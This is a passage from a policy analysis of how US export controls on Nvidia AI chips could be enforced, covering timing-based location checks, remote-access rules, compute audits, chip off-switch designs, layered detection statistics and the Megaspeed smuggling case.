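Megaspeed was a Singaporean cloud company, so the requirement would presumably have applied to it. It would not apply to an American cloud company, or to a front company posing as a university or a car maker. Nvidia's main way to make a customer install the software is to withhold future chips. This should work on a real cloud company that wants the next generation, but a broker who plans to make one large purchase and then disappear has nothing to lose by ignoring the requirement.

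Some sellers seem willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional base in Malaysia, called the new compliance measures "another hurdle" and worried about "vilifying an entire region" in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). But he said his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped it get approval for sales there.

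Fleet Intelligence reports how hard every chip is working, which an operator may consider commercially sensitive. A timing check needs much less information. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that it would reveal nothing about what a customer was doing with a chip and would not show the chip's exact location.

### Keys, relays and landmarks

The timing measures the distance to whatever signs the challenge. Normally that is the chip, but someone who has extracted the chip's key can sign with another device. Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools.

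If an attacker had to extract each chip's key separately, and each key took an expert days in a laboratory, the method would be impractical for large-scale smuggling. A design flaw that exposed the keys of a whole model would be far more serious, because landmarks could not reliably authenticate any chip of that model until Nvidia repaired the flaw, which might not be possible.

A relay is a machine in an approved place that passes the challenge on to a chip elsewhere and returns the chip's answer. It hides the chip's network address but can't shorten the response time, because the message still has to travel to the chip and back. A chip in Hainan that answered through a relay in Johor would still need at least 13 milliseconds. Relays become a problem when the time limit is too generous or the forbidden place is close by. They can also make position estimates unreliable if those estimates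 assume ordinary internet speeds, because some private lines are considerably faster.

The landmarks are ordinary servers, and someone could break into them and falsify the times. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a computer's estimated position by about 700 km. An error that size wouldn't make a chip in Hainan appear to be in Johor, but it could easily matter in Korea or Poland. Landmarks inside a rival state would be the most exposed, because its agents could physically access the machines. Spreading the landmarks among several companies and countries would help, as would running their timing software in a protected part of the processor that can prove nobody has altered it.

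If Nvidia runs all the landmarks, BIS also has to trust Nvidia, which earns money from the customers it is checking. Nvidia is unlikely to falsify results, but it might be slow to investigate an ambiguous result from a large buyer.

Avellar and Grunewald list most of these weaknesses and still rate the method "high". IAPS is more cautious, doubting that even the best timing methods would always locate chips held by a capable adversary. It compares them to a spam filter, which is worth having even though the cleverest messages get through. "Medium" seems more accurate for a state-linked buyer. The higher rating is fair for brokers, because the deception has to keep working for as long as the chips run, and a broker would have to sell that service along with the chips. A chip registry would make evasion harder still because, as IAPS points out, a smuggler would need chips already registered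 close to their real destination.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose would replace the stored key during the location check. No two chips of the same model are identical, and the test measures the small differences between them. A thief who had copied the key would still need a device that behaved like the original chip.

The prototype's best result was a perfect score, but the test was small. After 100 identifications without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, by the same rule of thumb that inspectors can use for samples. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, that would mean up to 3,000 wrong results in every round of checks.

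The fingerprint would also have to stay the same as a chip aged and heated up, and differ from that of every other chip in the registry. Someone would have to record it before the chip left the factory or, at the latest, when the chip could be shown to be in the right place, so the method offers little help with chips that smugglers already have. If the test takes much longer than producing a signature, the timing may also become less precise. For now, fingerprinting looks more promising as a second test for suspicious chips than as a replacement for keys.

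### Chips that don't answer

A smuggler can avoid location checks by keeping a chip offline if nobody investigates chips that stop responding. Even after installation, a chip may be offline for a legitimate reason, because some owners keep their data centres off outside networks for security.

Short gaps in replies are normal. On the Illinois supercomputer, servers were out of action for an average of seven minutes a day, or about 0.5 percent of the time, and maintenance could take up to 48 hours. If Malaysia had 200,000 registered chips with the same rate of downtime, about 1,000 would be silent at any given moment for innocent reasons. An hour without a reply is therefore no cause for suspicion, but a week without a reply or a repair record is a good reason to send an inspector.

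A harsher option is to have chips slow down or stop working when they can't verify their location. This would discourage smugglers from blocking location checks, because their customers want chips they can use. It would also slow or stop chips in an honest data centre if a broken undersea cable prevented verification. The unsigned design paper would allow this option only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy and security, and says it might require tamper-resistant hardware in future chips.

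A customer in Shenzhen may be using a chip remotely even if the chip responds from Johor in 2 milliseconds with a valid signature and a matching registry entry.

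## Use: who gets the computing power, and how much

A company can use rented AI chips remotely. Engineers in Shenzhen can log in to servers in Johor, upload their program and data, and download the result, which may be a finished AI model, while the chips stay in the declared building. US rules long let a Chinese company rent time on one of Nvidia's best processors even if it could not legally buy one, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

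Rented chips may supply something like 15 percent of China's computing power, but this figure is uncertain. It is the difference between Grunewald's estimate for smuggled and rented chips together and Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips alone, and the two estimates may not define the total in the same way.

Renting chips through the cloud avoids the markup on smuggled ones and lets the renter switch when a newer chip comes out. But the cloud provider knows the account exists and can close it, so governments can regulate the provider.

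### The position before November 2026

BIS used to hold that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. It gave this advice in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's view depended on what the foreign user received. Shipping a server abroad or letting someone there download controlled software is an export, but BIS did not treat letting them use software on an American server as one. This applied only if they received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

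This distinction works fairly well for ordinary business software but badly for AI chips. The export rules are meant to withhold the chips' computing power, and a renter gets that power without receiving anything that BIS would count as an export.

BIS had some narrower powers. It could restrict remote users through licence conditions, as it did in the January 2026 rule on sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). It had also stated in May 2025 that "US persons" who help to train AI models may need a licence if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation headquartered in an embargoed country. This rule usefully applies to any amount of computing power, but it does not bind a Malaysian cloud company with no Americans involved.

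The Remote Access Security Act would go further, letting BIS regulate remote access to advanced computing power when the access threatens national security or foreign policy. Michael Lawler's House version dates from April 2025 and David McCormick's Senate version from December 2025. The bill was still under consideration in July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald. BIS issued the November rule without waiting for the bill to pass.

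### Which data centres the rule covers

Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to export chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, says that the rule treats remote access as an export, although strictly speaking it still regulates the chips.

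A chip that goes from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Virginia has not been exported, so a Chinese company that rents it would seem to escape the export control. This reading fits the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, which refers to data centres in third countries. The Remote Access Security Act could cover the Virginia case, because it would regulate remote access itself.

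The control covers AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Outside the United States, the data centre's location makes no difference. American ownership makes no difference either, because the exemption for it is part of the separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries.

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, summed across all the chips involved. An H200 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

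It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all such customers together. In introducing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rented 700 H200s in the same building, each would be below the limit, but together they would have more than nine times the limit. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies address the threshold and how computing power is added up toward it in their comments on the rule.

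TPP measures how fast the chips can work, and the limit does not restrict how long a customer may keep them. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H200s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. A customer can therefore do a lot of computing over time without exceeding the limit.

The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But a company can use the same chips to train a language model, and an operator can't tell from the number of chips which it is doing. So the exemption depends on the customer's honesty unless the operator checks what the customer is running.

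### Who counts as a Chinese customer

A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS already applied the same test to companies that buy chips. The operator has to trace each customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent. If a Singaporean firm belongs to a holding company in Dubai, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen, the Singaporean firm counts as Chinese.

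The test is harder to apply to a start-up that has moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore but left most of its engineers behind, or to a company in which a Chinese fund holds 40 percent. Read literally, the test covers neither if the move was real and the fund is not a parent. But the rule also requires exporters and data centres to carry out due diligence, which is broader than the licence test and should reveal the Chinese fund's stake. BIS's summary of the rule contains no guidance on what an operator should do after finding such a stake.

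Operators also have to consider their customers' customers, because the control covers indirect access. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners would pass any check on its ownership, but it might rent 1,000 chips and let a company in Shenzhen use them.

The seller's duty depends on the EAR's usual "knowledge" standard. If a data centre takes on such customers only after the sale, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must apply. BIS decides applications case by case.

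Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". That threat is weak against an operator that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements "contestable".

None of this gives BIS a regular count of how much computing power each customer uses. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions monthly reports, but those are a condition of the exemption for American-owned buyers in the five countries. In its summary, BIS tells operators to investigate their customers but doesn't mention reporting how much each one uses. BIS may therefore have to rely on the operator to say whether a customer has 700 chips or 7,000.

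Operators seem to be taking the rule seriously. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since BIS issued the rule. Some of those customers may be waiting for licences. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese AI companies may move training to China and run their finished models abroad. This would make the limit easier to avoid, because training a large model usually needs many closely connected chips, while a company can answer users' questions from several small, unconnected sites.

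### A compute provisioning audit

Avellar and Grunewald propose a "compute provisioning audit" to check how much computing power each customer receives. They wrote before the November rule and had in mind a cap on what foreign cloud providers may sell to customers outside the United States, but the method would also work for the new limit with small changes.

The provider first collects its records for the period and links them to each customer's identifier. No single record is enough:

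| Record | What it shows | Why it may mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allocation logs | Which chips the provider assigned to which customer, and when | The provider can edit them, and an assigned chip may be idle |
| Billing records | How many chip-hours the customer paid for | They omit free use and the provider's own work |
| Utilisation readings | How much of their peak speed the chips reached | Some software reports only that a chip was busy, not how much it calculated |
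| Power data | How much electricity the chips or the building used | They give only a rough idea of the work done |

The provider then calculates each customer's total:

compute = peak rate × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H200 on 16-bit numbers, and averages 40 percent of that. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 1,000, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

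Utilisation is the most uncertain input. At 30 percent the total would be 2.3 × 10^24, and at 50 percent it would be 3.9 × 10^24. Avellar and Grunewald would let providers that can't measure utilisation multiply the billed hours by a default rate or estimate the work from power use. A default rate makes customers easier to compare, but it undercounts the work of those who use their chips most efficiently, who are likely to include the serious AI developers.

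The peak rate also needs a standard definition. An H200 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so two totals for the same rental could differ by a factor of two. TPP avoids this because it multiplies the speed by the bit length.

Finally, the provider adds up each customer's jobs, compares the result with the hours it billed, and reports to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. To limit the burden, the audit could cover only customers above a certain number of chip-hours in places with a high risk of forbidden use.

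The provider does nearly all of this work itself, and it may not want to lose a good customer. Comparing its records with one another will catch mistakes, but a careful provider can make false records agree. An auditor also needs figures from another source, which could be a chip registry. If the registry lists 1,000 chips at a site, those chips can provide at most 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days. A provider that reports 1.3 million chip-hours of paid use has to explain the other 860,000 as idle time, repairs or its own work.

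The electricity bill is another check, because it comes from the power company rather than the provider. Suppose a busy chip and its share of the server draw 1 kilowatt, and an idle one draws 0.3. Cooling aside, the site should have used about 1.6 million kilowatt-hours. If the bill shows 2.1 million, somebody was probably using the chips the provider described as idle.

### What the total hides

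A total of 3 × 10^24 operations shows that the customer had enough computing power for a substantial training run, but not that it trained anything. It could have spent the 90 days answering users' questions, recommending videos or running thousands of small experiments. The total also doesn't show how the customer spread the work over time, since 3,000 chips would reach the same figure in 30 days. The rule limits the number of chips in use at once, so an auditor checking compliance would need the allocation logs as well as the total.

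The reports may also arrive too late. If they are due every six months, a customer could finish a 90-day training run and download the model before BIS learned of it. Inspectors can look for a missing server, but closing a customer's account won't recover a model they have already downloaded.

A customer can also divide its work among several providers. If a Chinese company rented 700 H200s from each of four unconnected providers, each provider would correctly report a customer below the limit, although the company would be renting nearly four times the limit in total. Splitting one training run between distant providers is awkward, but a company can easily use different providers for separate experiments and for running finished models.

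Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud providers share information with each other, as banks do to detect fraud. Customers would be hard to recognise because they can split a rental among shell companies as easily as an order for chips, so the system would only be as good as the providers' KYC checks. Cloud companies may also dislike showing their customer lists to competitors. They could avoid this by sending their reports to BIS for matching, but BIS would need staff to follow up the matches and would still lack data from providers that don't report.

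The audit gets a "medium" rating for how hard it is to evade. That seems right if an outsider checks the provider's figures. If nobody does, "low" would be closer, because one dishonest provider could defeat the audit by leaving out a customer.

### Who, how much and what

A cloud provider can monitor its customers to different depths, and each one answers a different question:

| Question | What the provider needs | What it can't establish |
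| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the customer? | Identity documents, ownership records and payment details | Whether the customer is passing its access to someone else |
| How much did it use? | Allocation logs, billing records and power data | What the work was for |
| What did it run? | The customer's code, data or model, or detailed readings from the chips | What the customer will do with the results |

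Providers already need most of the information for the first two questions to bill their customers. Finding out what a customer ran is much more intrusive. A hospital may be processing patients' records, and a bank may be testing a trading strategy. An AI company's model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A provider that could read all this would attract thieves, and some providers compete with their customers in AI.

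Providers that want to check what customers are running may be unable to, because the H100 and later chips can encrypt a customer's work so that the provider can't read it. Customers have good reasons to buy this protection, and banning it would make honest customers less secure.

Readings from the chips can partly resolve this conflict. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while use of a finished model rises and falls over its users' day, so a provider could often tell the two apart without seeing any code or data. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects readings of how busy each chip is. But such patterns can't show whether a model is for designing medicines or weapons, and a customer could disguise them at some cost. States that want to check each other's workloads face the same conflict, with less trust between them.

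Measuring how much computing power customers use is also a poor way to catch weapons work that needs little of it. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a determined group could obtain enough at home or from smugglers. A customer that rented 64 chips for a week at 40 percent utilisation would use about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, half a percent of the total in the earlier example. Running a model that someone else has trained could take far less. A threshold aimed at large AI developers would not cover such a customer, and lowering it far enough would bring in many universities and small companies.

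Limits on computing power are therefore better suited to slowing a rival's development of advanced models than to preventing a particular dangerous project. To prevent such a project, knowing who the customer is probably matters more than knowing how much computing power the customer used.

### G42's framework

At least one large operator has offered to make its customers' use more visible. In February 2026, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced an "assurance compute framework" for American AI infrastructure in Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the framework is meant to make the end use of computing power transparent and is still under development.

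G42 has a commercial reason to report on end use, since it needs American chips and American officials want to know who will use them. Its framework could show whether a provider can do so without driving customers away. The reports will be more useful if G42 lets an outsider check them against the logs, the chip count and the electricity bill than if it only publishes its own account.

### An allowance that runs out

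Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, goes beyond detection and proposes chips that stop by themselves unless someone keeps renewing their permission to work. The design adds thousands of small circuits called security blocks to each chip. It works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends these numbers to an authoriser, such as a government regulator.
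3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for each number and sends the licences back.
4. Each block checks its licence and increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with every operation that the block controls, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. The chips stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet. If a smuggler kept a chip offline to hide it from location checks, its licence would soon run out and it would stop working.

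The design should also be hard to break. A thief who defeats one block gains little, because the others still control essential parts of the chip, and tampering with thousands of them would probably damage it. The blocks need only a public key to check a licence, so the main design stores no secret on the chip for anyone to extract. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

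These are estimates for a design, not results from a working chip. Petrie's main assumed opponent is a secret private project with about $1 billion, trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. A state with its own chip engineers is harder to defend against, especially if it helped design or make the chips.

The most obvious danger is theft or loss of the authoriser's keys. Someone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and because the matching public key is built into the circuit, nobody could simply replace it on chips already sold. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would be permanently useless once their allowances ran out. Each backup protects against loss but gives thieves another target. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

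Network failures could stop honest users too. Licences that last several days would give operators time to restore the connection, and in an emergency they could use a satellite link or carry the licences in on a storage device. But the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so if a data centre lost its electricity and its network connection together, its chips would not restart until new licences arrived. A design flaw in the blocks could also disable chips that their owners were using lawfully.

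Some owners would worry that the chips could leak data. Each request for licences involves about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers, in which a malicious designer could hide stolen data. If 1,000 chips each made one request a day, they would send about 10 megabytes daily, so leaking a 500-gigabyte model would take more than a century. But a password or cryptographic key would fit in a single request. Operators that keep their data centres off outside networks for security would find this risk especially hard to accept.

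The proposal would also take years to have much effect, because chip designers would have to adopt it and the new chips would have to replace the old ones. It can't be added to the H100s and H200s already in use.

For rented chips, an allowance would give BIS leverage but little information about who is using them, because a licence shows only that the authoriser has approved the chip. If a data centre served forbidden customers or refused an audit, the authoriser could withhold its next licences, but this would also cut off every other customer using those chips. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular models or approved workloads. Such chips could block one forbidden user without affecting the others, but customers would first have to tell the authoriser what they wanted to run.

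## How the checkpoints support one another

No single check catches every kind of diversion. The table shows the stages at which someone could notice each of four common routes.

| Route | Authorisation | Transfer | Installation | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False buyer | Yes, if someone traces the owners | Rarely, because the papers are genuine | Only if the chips have left or the site could never hold them | Only if the chips have left or customer records reveal the real user |
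| Loss in transit | No | Yes, if a carrier's records or a tracker contradict the buyer | Yes, because the chips aren't at the site | Yes, because the chips miss their deadline to respond |
| Removal after installation | No | No | Yes, at the next inspection | Yes, because replies slow down or stop |
| Rental to a forbidden user | Partly, if the seller asks who the buyer's customers are | No | No | Only in customer records |

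Chips going missing in transit is the easiest problem to detect, because the loss can be noticed at three of the stages. Rental to a forbidden user is the hardest, because only the customer records can reveal it, and the operator keeps those records.

A false buyer can be almost as difficult to detect. If it sends the chips on to China, later checks may find them missing. But if a company with hidden Chinese owners keeps its chips in Malaysia, they will pass every location check, and the best chance of discovering who owns the company is before the sale.

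### Escalation

Avellar and Grunewald suggest timing a chip's replies as a first line of detection, because it is cheap and can run continuously. They would use video inspections or walkthroughs to corroborate the results periodically and hold visits in reserve. AI Frontiers similarly argues that location checks are useful even if a smuggler could defeat them, because an imperfect early signal would still help BIS decide where to send its few investigators.

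Suppose that 64 chips in a Johor data centre stop responding one Monday while the rest of the building replies as usual. The response might go like this:

1. For the first few days BIS only checks whether the operator has logged a repair.
2. After a week with no reply and no repair record, BIS asks the operator to explain.
3. If the explanation is weak, an auditor directs a live video walkthrough to the racks where the chip registry places those chips, and has the staff open the servers.
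4. If the racks are empty or the operator stalls, inspectors visit. They also check a random sample of the other chips, since an operator who sold eight servers may have sold more.
5. If the inspectors confirm the loss, BIS opens an investigation and can hold up the operator's next licence in the meantime.

Each step costs more than the one before and is harder to fake, but each also warns the operator. A week of silence followed by a question gives the operator plenty of time to bring eight servers back from southern China or fill the racks with replicas. If BIS already distrusts the operator, it should go straight to an unannounced visit. It should also skip the video walkthrough if it is unsure which country the building is in, because a walkthrough is poor evidence of that.

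BIS also needs to inspect some chips that have raised no alarm. If inspectors visit only chips that fail the timing check, nobody will find out how many smugglers the check misses. Inspectors could pick chips at random from those that have always replied on time. If all 59 chips in a sample are in their racks, BIS can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of the chips that always reply on time are elsewhere. If several of the sampled chips are missing, someone has found a way round the timing check.

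### Combining the detection rates

Suppose that three checks catch 30, 50 and 60 percent of diversions. If they are independent, the share of diversions that escapes all three is:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14

Together the checks catch the other 86 percent, although none catches more than 60 percent alone. This is the main argument for layering them, and it means that a check rated "low" can still be worth having.

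The checks are independent if a smuggler who gets past one is no more likely than any other smuggler to get past the next. This is hard to achieve. For example, all three checks might compare the chips with an inventory that the operator wrote. An operator could then get past all three by leaving the stolen chips off the list, and the combination may catch no more than the 60 percent that the best check catches alone.

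Even partial overlap in what the checks miss can greatly reduce the share of diversions they catch together. Suppose that a false inventory defeats all three checks in a quarter of diversions, and that the checks are independent in the rest. They would have to catch 40, 67 and 80 percent of the remaining cases to keep their individual overall rates the same. Together they would catch 96 percent of those cases, or only 72 percent of all diversions. If the false inventory defeated the checks in 40 percent of diversions, the total would fall to 60 percent, and the two weaker checks would catch nothing that the strongest missed.

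Repeating a check has the same limitation. If a check catches 30 percent of diversions, five independent rounds would catch 83 percent. But a smuggler whose relay works in one round will probably still have it in the next, so the true figure could stay close to 30 percent.

Delay-based verification, attestation in the server room and a test at an embassy all depend on the secret key inside the chip. If smugglers learned to extract the keys from every chip of a given model, all three checks would become unreliable together. Reading serial numbers and looking for signs of tampering would still work, so it makes sense to keep doing both even after better methods are available.

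The most useful addition to a scheme is often a record from somebody with no reason to help the operator, such as a carrier, an electricity company or the importing country's customs service. Checks that cover different routes can together catch more than independent checks would. If one check caught only thefts in transit and another caught only removals from data centres, their detection rates would add together.

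### False alarms

A check that runs on every chip also raises false alarms about chips that honest owners hold. Suppose smugglers have diverted 2 percent of a million chips, and the check detects 90 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It raises 18,000 real alarms and 9,800 false ones, so about 65 percent of the alarms are real.

This share depends heavily on the inputs, as the following table shows for the same million chips and the same 90 percent detection rate:

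| Chips diverted | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 95% |
| 2% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 2% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |

An alarm is weaker evidence of smuggling in a country where smuggling is rare, even if the equipment works equally well there. If BIS treated all alarms alike, it would spend much of its time investigating honest operators in low-risk countries.

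Daily testing makes this worse. If compliant chips failed at random 1 percent of the time, about a quarter of them would fail at least once in a month. Requiring several failures in a row would remove most of these random failures, but not those caused by a permanently slow connection, which will make the same chip fail every day.

Catching more diversions can also mean raising more false alarms. The three checks in the earlier example catch 86 percent of diversions only if BIS acts on an alarm from any of them. If each check independently flags 1 percent of the chips that have not been diverted, about 3 percent of those chips will set off at least one alarm. BIS would then face about 29,100 false alarms and 17,200 real ones, so only 37 percent of the alarms would be real.

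Escalation does the reverse, because a second check has to confirm the first. Suppose that BIS follows up the original 27,800 alarms by video. The video check clears 90 percent of the false alarms, but because some scenes are staged, it also clears 20 percent of the real ones. That leaves inspectors with 14,400 real alarms and 980 false ones, so about 94 percent of their cases are real. However, the scheme now catches 72 percent of diverted chips instead of 90 percent. Visiting a random selection of the sites that passed the video check would catch some of the diversion it missed.

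In practice BIS would investigate whole data centres rather than individual chips, which makes the job easier than these totals suggest. In a data centre with 1,000 chips, random errors would produce about ten false alarms, while an operator that had sold all its chips would produce about 900 alarms. That difference is easy to see, but a broken network cable could also cut off all 1,000 chips at once, so BIS would still have to ask the operator what had happened.

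### CSET's simulations

Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET's researchers have tried to work out which checks are worth paying for. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. The others, including inventory management tools, video, mail-in inspections and satellite positioning, all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

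Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria, which only two methods currently do. Video isn't one of them, but it can still be the middle step in an escalation scheme. The criteria are for methods that a company could rely on to show where its chips are. Video used as a middle step doesn't have to be as conclusive, because inspectors can still visit if the footage leaves doubts.

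The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, they modelled the cost of physical inspections and of timing, and how many diverted chips each method was expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario.

A rough calculation suggests that this result depends on repeated checks. At the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range, landmark servers and firmware would cost about $13 million a year. The landmarks cost much the same however many data centres they cover, so this comes to $130,000 per site for 100 sites and $13,000 for 1,000. BIS could surely inspect a building once for $130,000, and perhaps for $13,000, so timing isn't necessarily cheaper for a single round of checks. But monthly visits would cost 12 times as much as annual ones, and an operator who sells chips the day after an annual visit has a year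 before the next. Inspections would look better if many smugglers could defeat the timing check, or if a large share of the chips were still in crates.

Ten million scenarios are also weaker evidence than they sound, because they are all runs of one model. They show that the result holds when the model's inputs change, but not what happens if smugglers find a form of evasion that the model leaves out.

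BIS still has reason to visit data centres. In the false-alarm example, an inspector who followed up an alarm would have a 65 percent chance of finding a diverted chip, about 32 times the 2 percent chance from picking a chip at random. Feldgoise calls inspections a useful supplement to timing, especially for follow-on enforcement. He also expects location checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but says the size of this effect is unknowable. A count of detected chips per dollar does not include it.

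### Accredited auditors

BIS has too few people to follow up thousands of alarms, so Avellar and Grunewald would give much of the work to accredited auditors. The auditors could review a seller's KYC checks, compare shipping documents, lead video walkthroughs, visit data centres and examine cloud companies' records.

Sellers already do some auditing. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. But one of the men charged in the Super Micro smuggling case, which no court has yet decided, co-founded the company. The case shows why checks on customers shouldn't depend entirely on the firm that sells to them.

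Outside auditors don't sell chips, but if exporters or data centres choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that finds many problems may lose business to one that finds few. BIS could counter this by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a fund that all exporters pay into, and sending its own officers to recheck some sites.

The threat of losing accreditation may not be enough to stop auditors from taking bribes. Suppose an auditor's accreditation is worth $5 million in future profits, and BIS rechecks one report in 20. A false report then costs the auditor $250,000 on average. At the price per chip in the Super Micro case, 1,000 chips cost about $32 million, and at the usual markup they would sell in China for $16 million to $32 million more. A smuggler could easily pay the auditor several times its expected loss. Criminal penalties for individual auditors would make bribery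 riskier, and assigning auditors late and at random would make it harder for the smuggler to know whom to bribe.

BIS should probably have one auditor vet the buyer and another inspect the data centre, and send each the original records instead of the other's summary. Using one auditor for every stage would be efficient, since it would already know from the export documents which serial numbers to look for in the racks, but one corrupt or careless firm could then defeat every check at once, much as a false inventory would.

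### Megaspeed, stage by stage

The location of about 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case is still in dispute. The case is a good test for a layered scheme because several of the checkpoints recorded something.

The best-established facts come from a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers conducted an on-site end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement does not include the result of the check or any claim that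 anyone diverted chips.

**Authorisation.** The main question at this stage was who owned Megaspeed. According to New York Times reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, the company emerged in 2023 when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors, set up a unit in Singapore. It bought its Nvidia hardware through Aivres, the Californian arm of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Aivres could buy the chips lawfully because it was an American company.

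Nvidia said it had checked and found that Megaspeed was owned by a company outside China and had no shareholders in China. The Times traced the ownership to shell firms run from Shanghai, and Kondi describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, its suppliers would have needed licences. Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) rules would have required someone to establish whether it was before the sale.

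Customs records gave the most useful information at the transfer checkpoint. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg finding that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Nvidia's ban evidently did not stop the supply, and Nvidia could not have learned this from its own order book.

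Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Grunewald instead describes the 50,000 as chips that Nvidia failed to find when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025. Both accounts may be right. If Nvidia worked from a sales list that omitted 50,000 chips, it could have found everything on the list and sincerely reported that nothing was missing. It did tell Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be. This is only one possible explanation, but we should expect this kind of failure when an inspection relies on an incomplete inventory. Timing could also explain some of the gap, since the November imports alone would make up about a third of it if they arrived after the count.

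**Installation.** Tom's Hardware, again following the Times, says BIS inspectors visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024 and found servers still sealed in their crates. The servers might have been awaiting re-export, or the building might not have been ready. Recording the serial numbers and returning a few months later would have helped to show which. The next check in the official timeline was in June 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) places it in Singapore, so it may have revealed little about whether the servers in Malaysia had been installed.

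Nvidia's audit also has problems. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang has said it "counted every one". Nvidia has not published the number it found in the warehouses. An outside auditor with a list of serial numbers could settle the matter fairly quickly. Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit of its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The result will be far more convincing if the auditor starts from import records rather than Megaspeed's own list.

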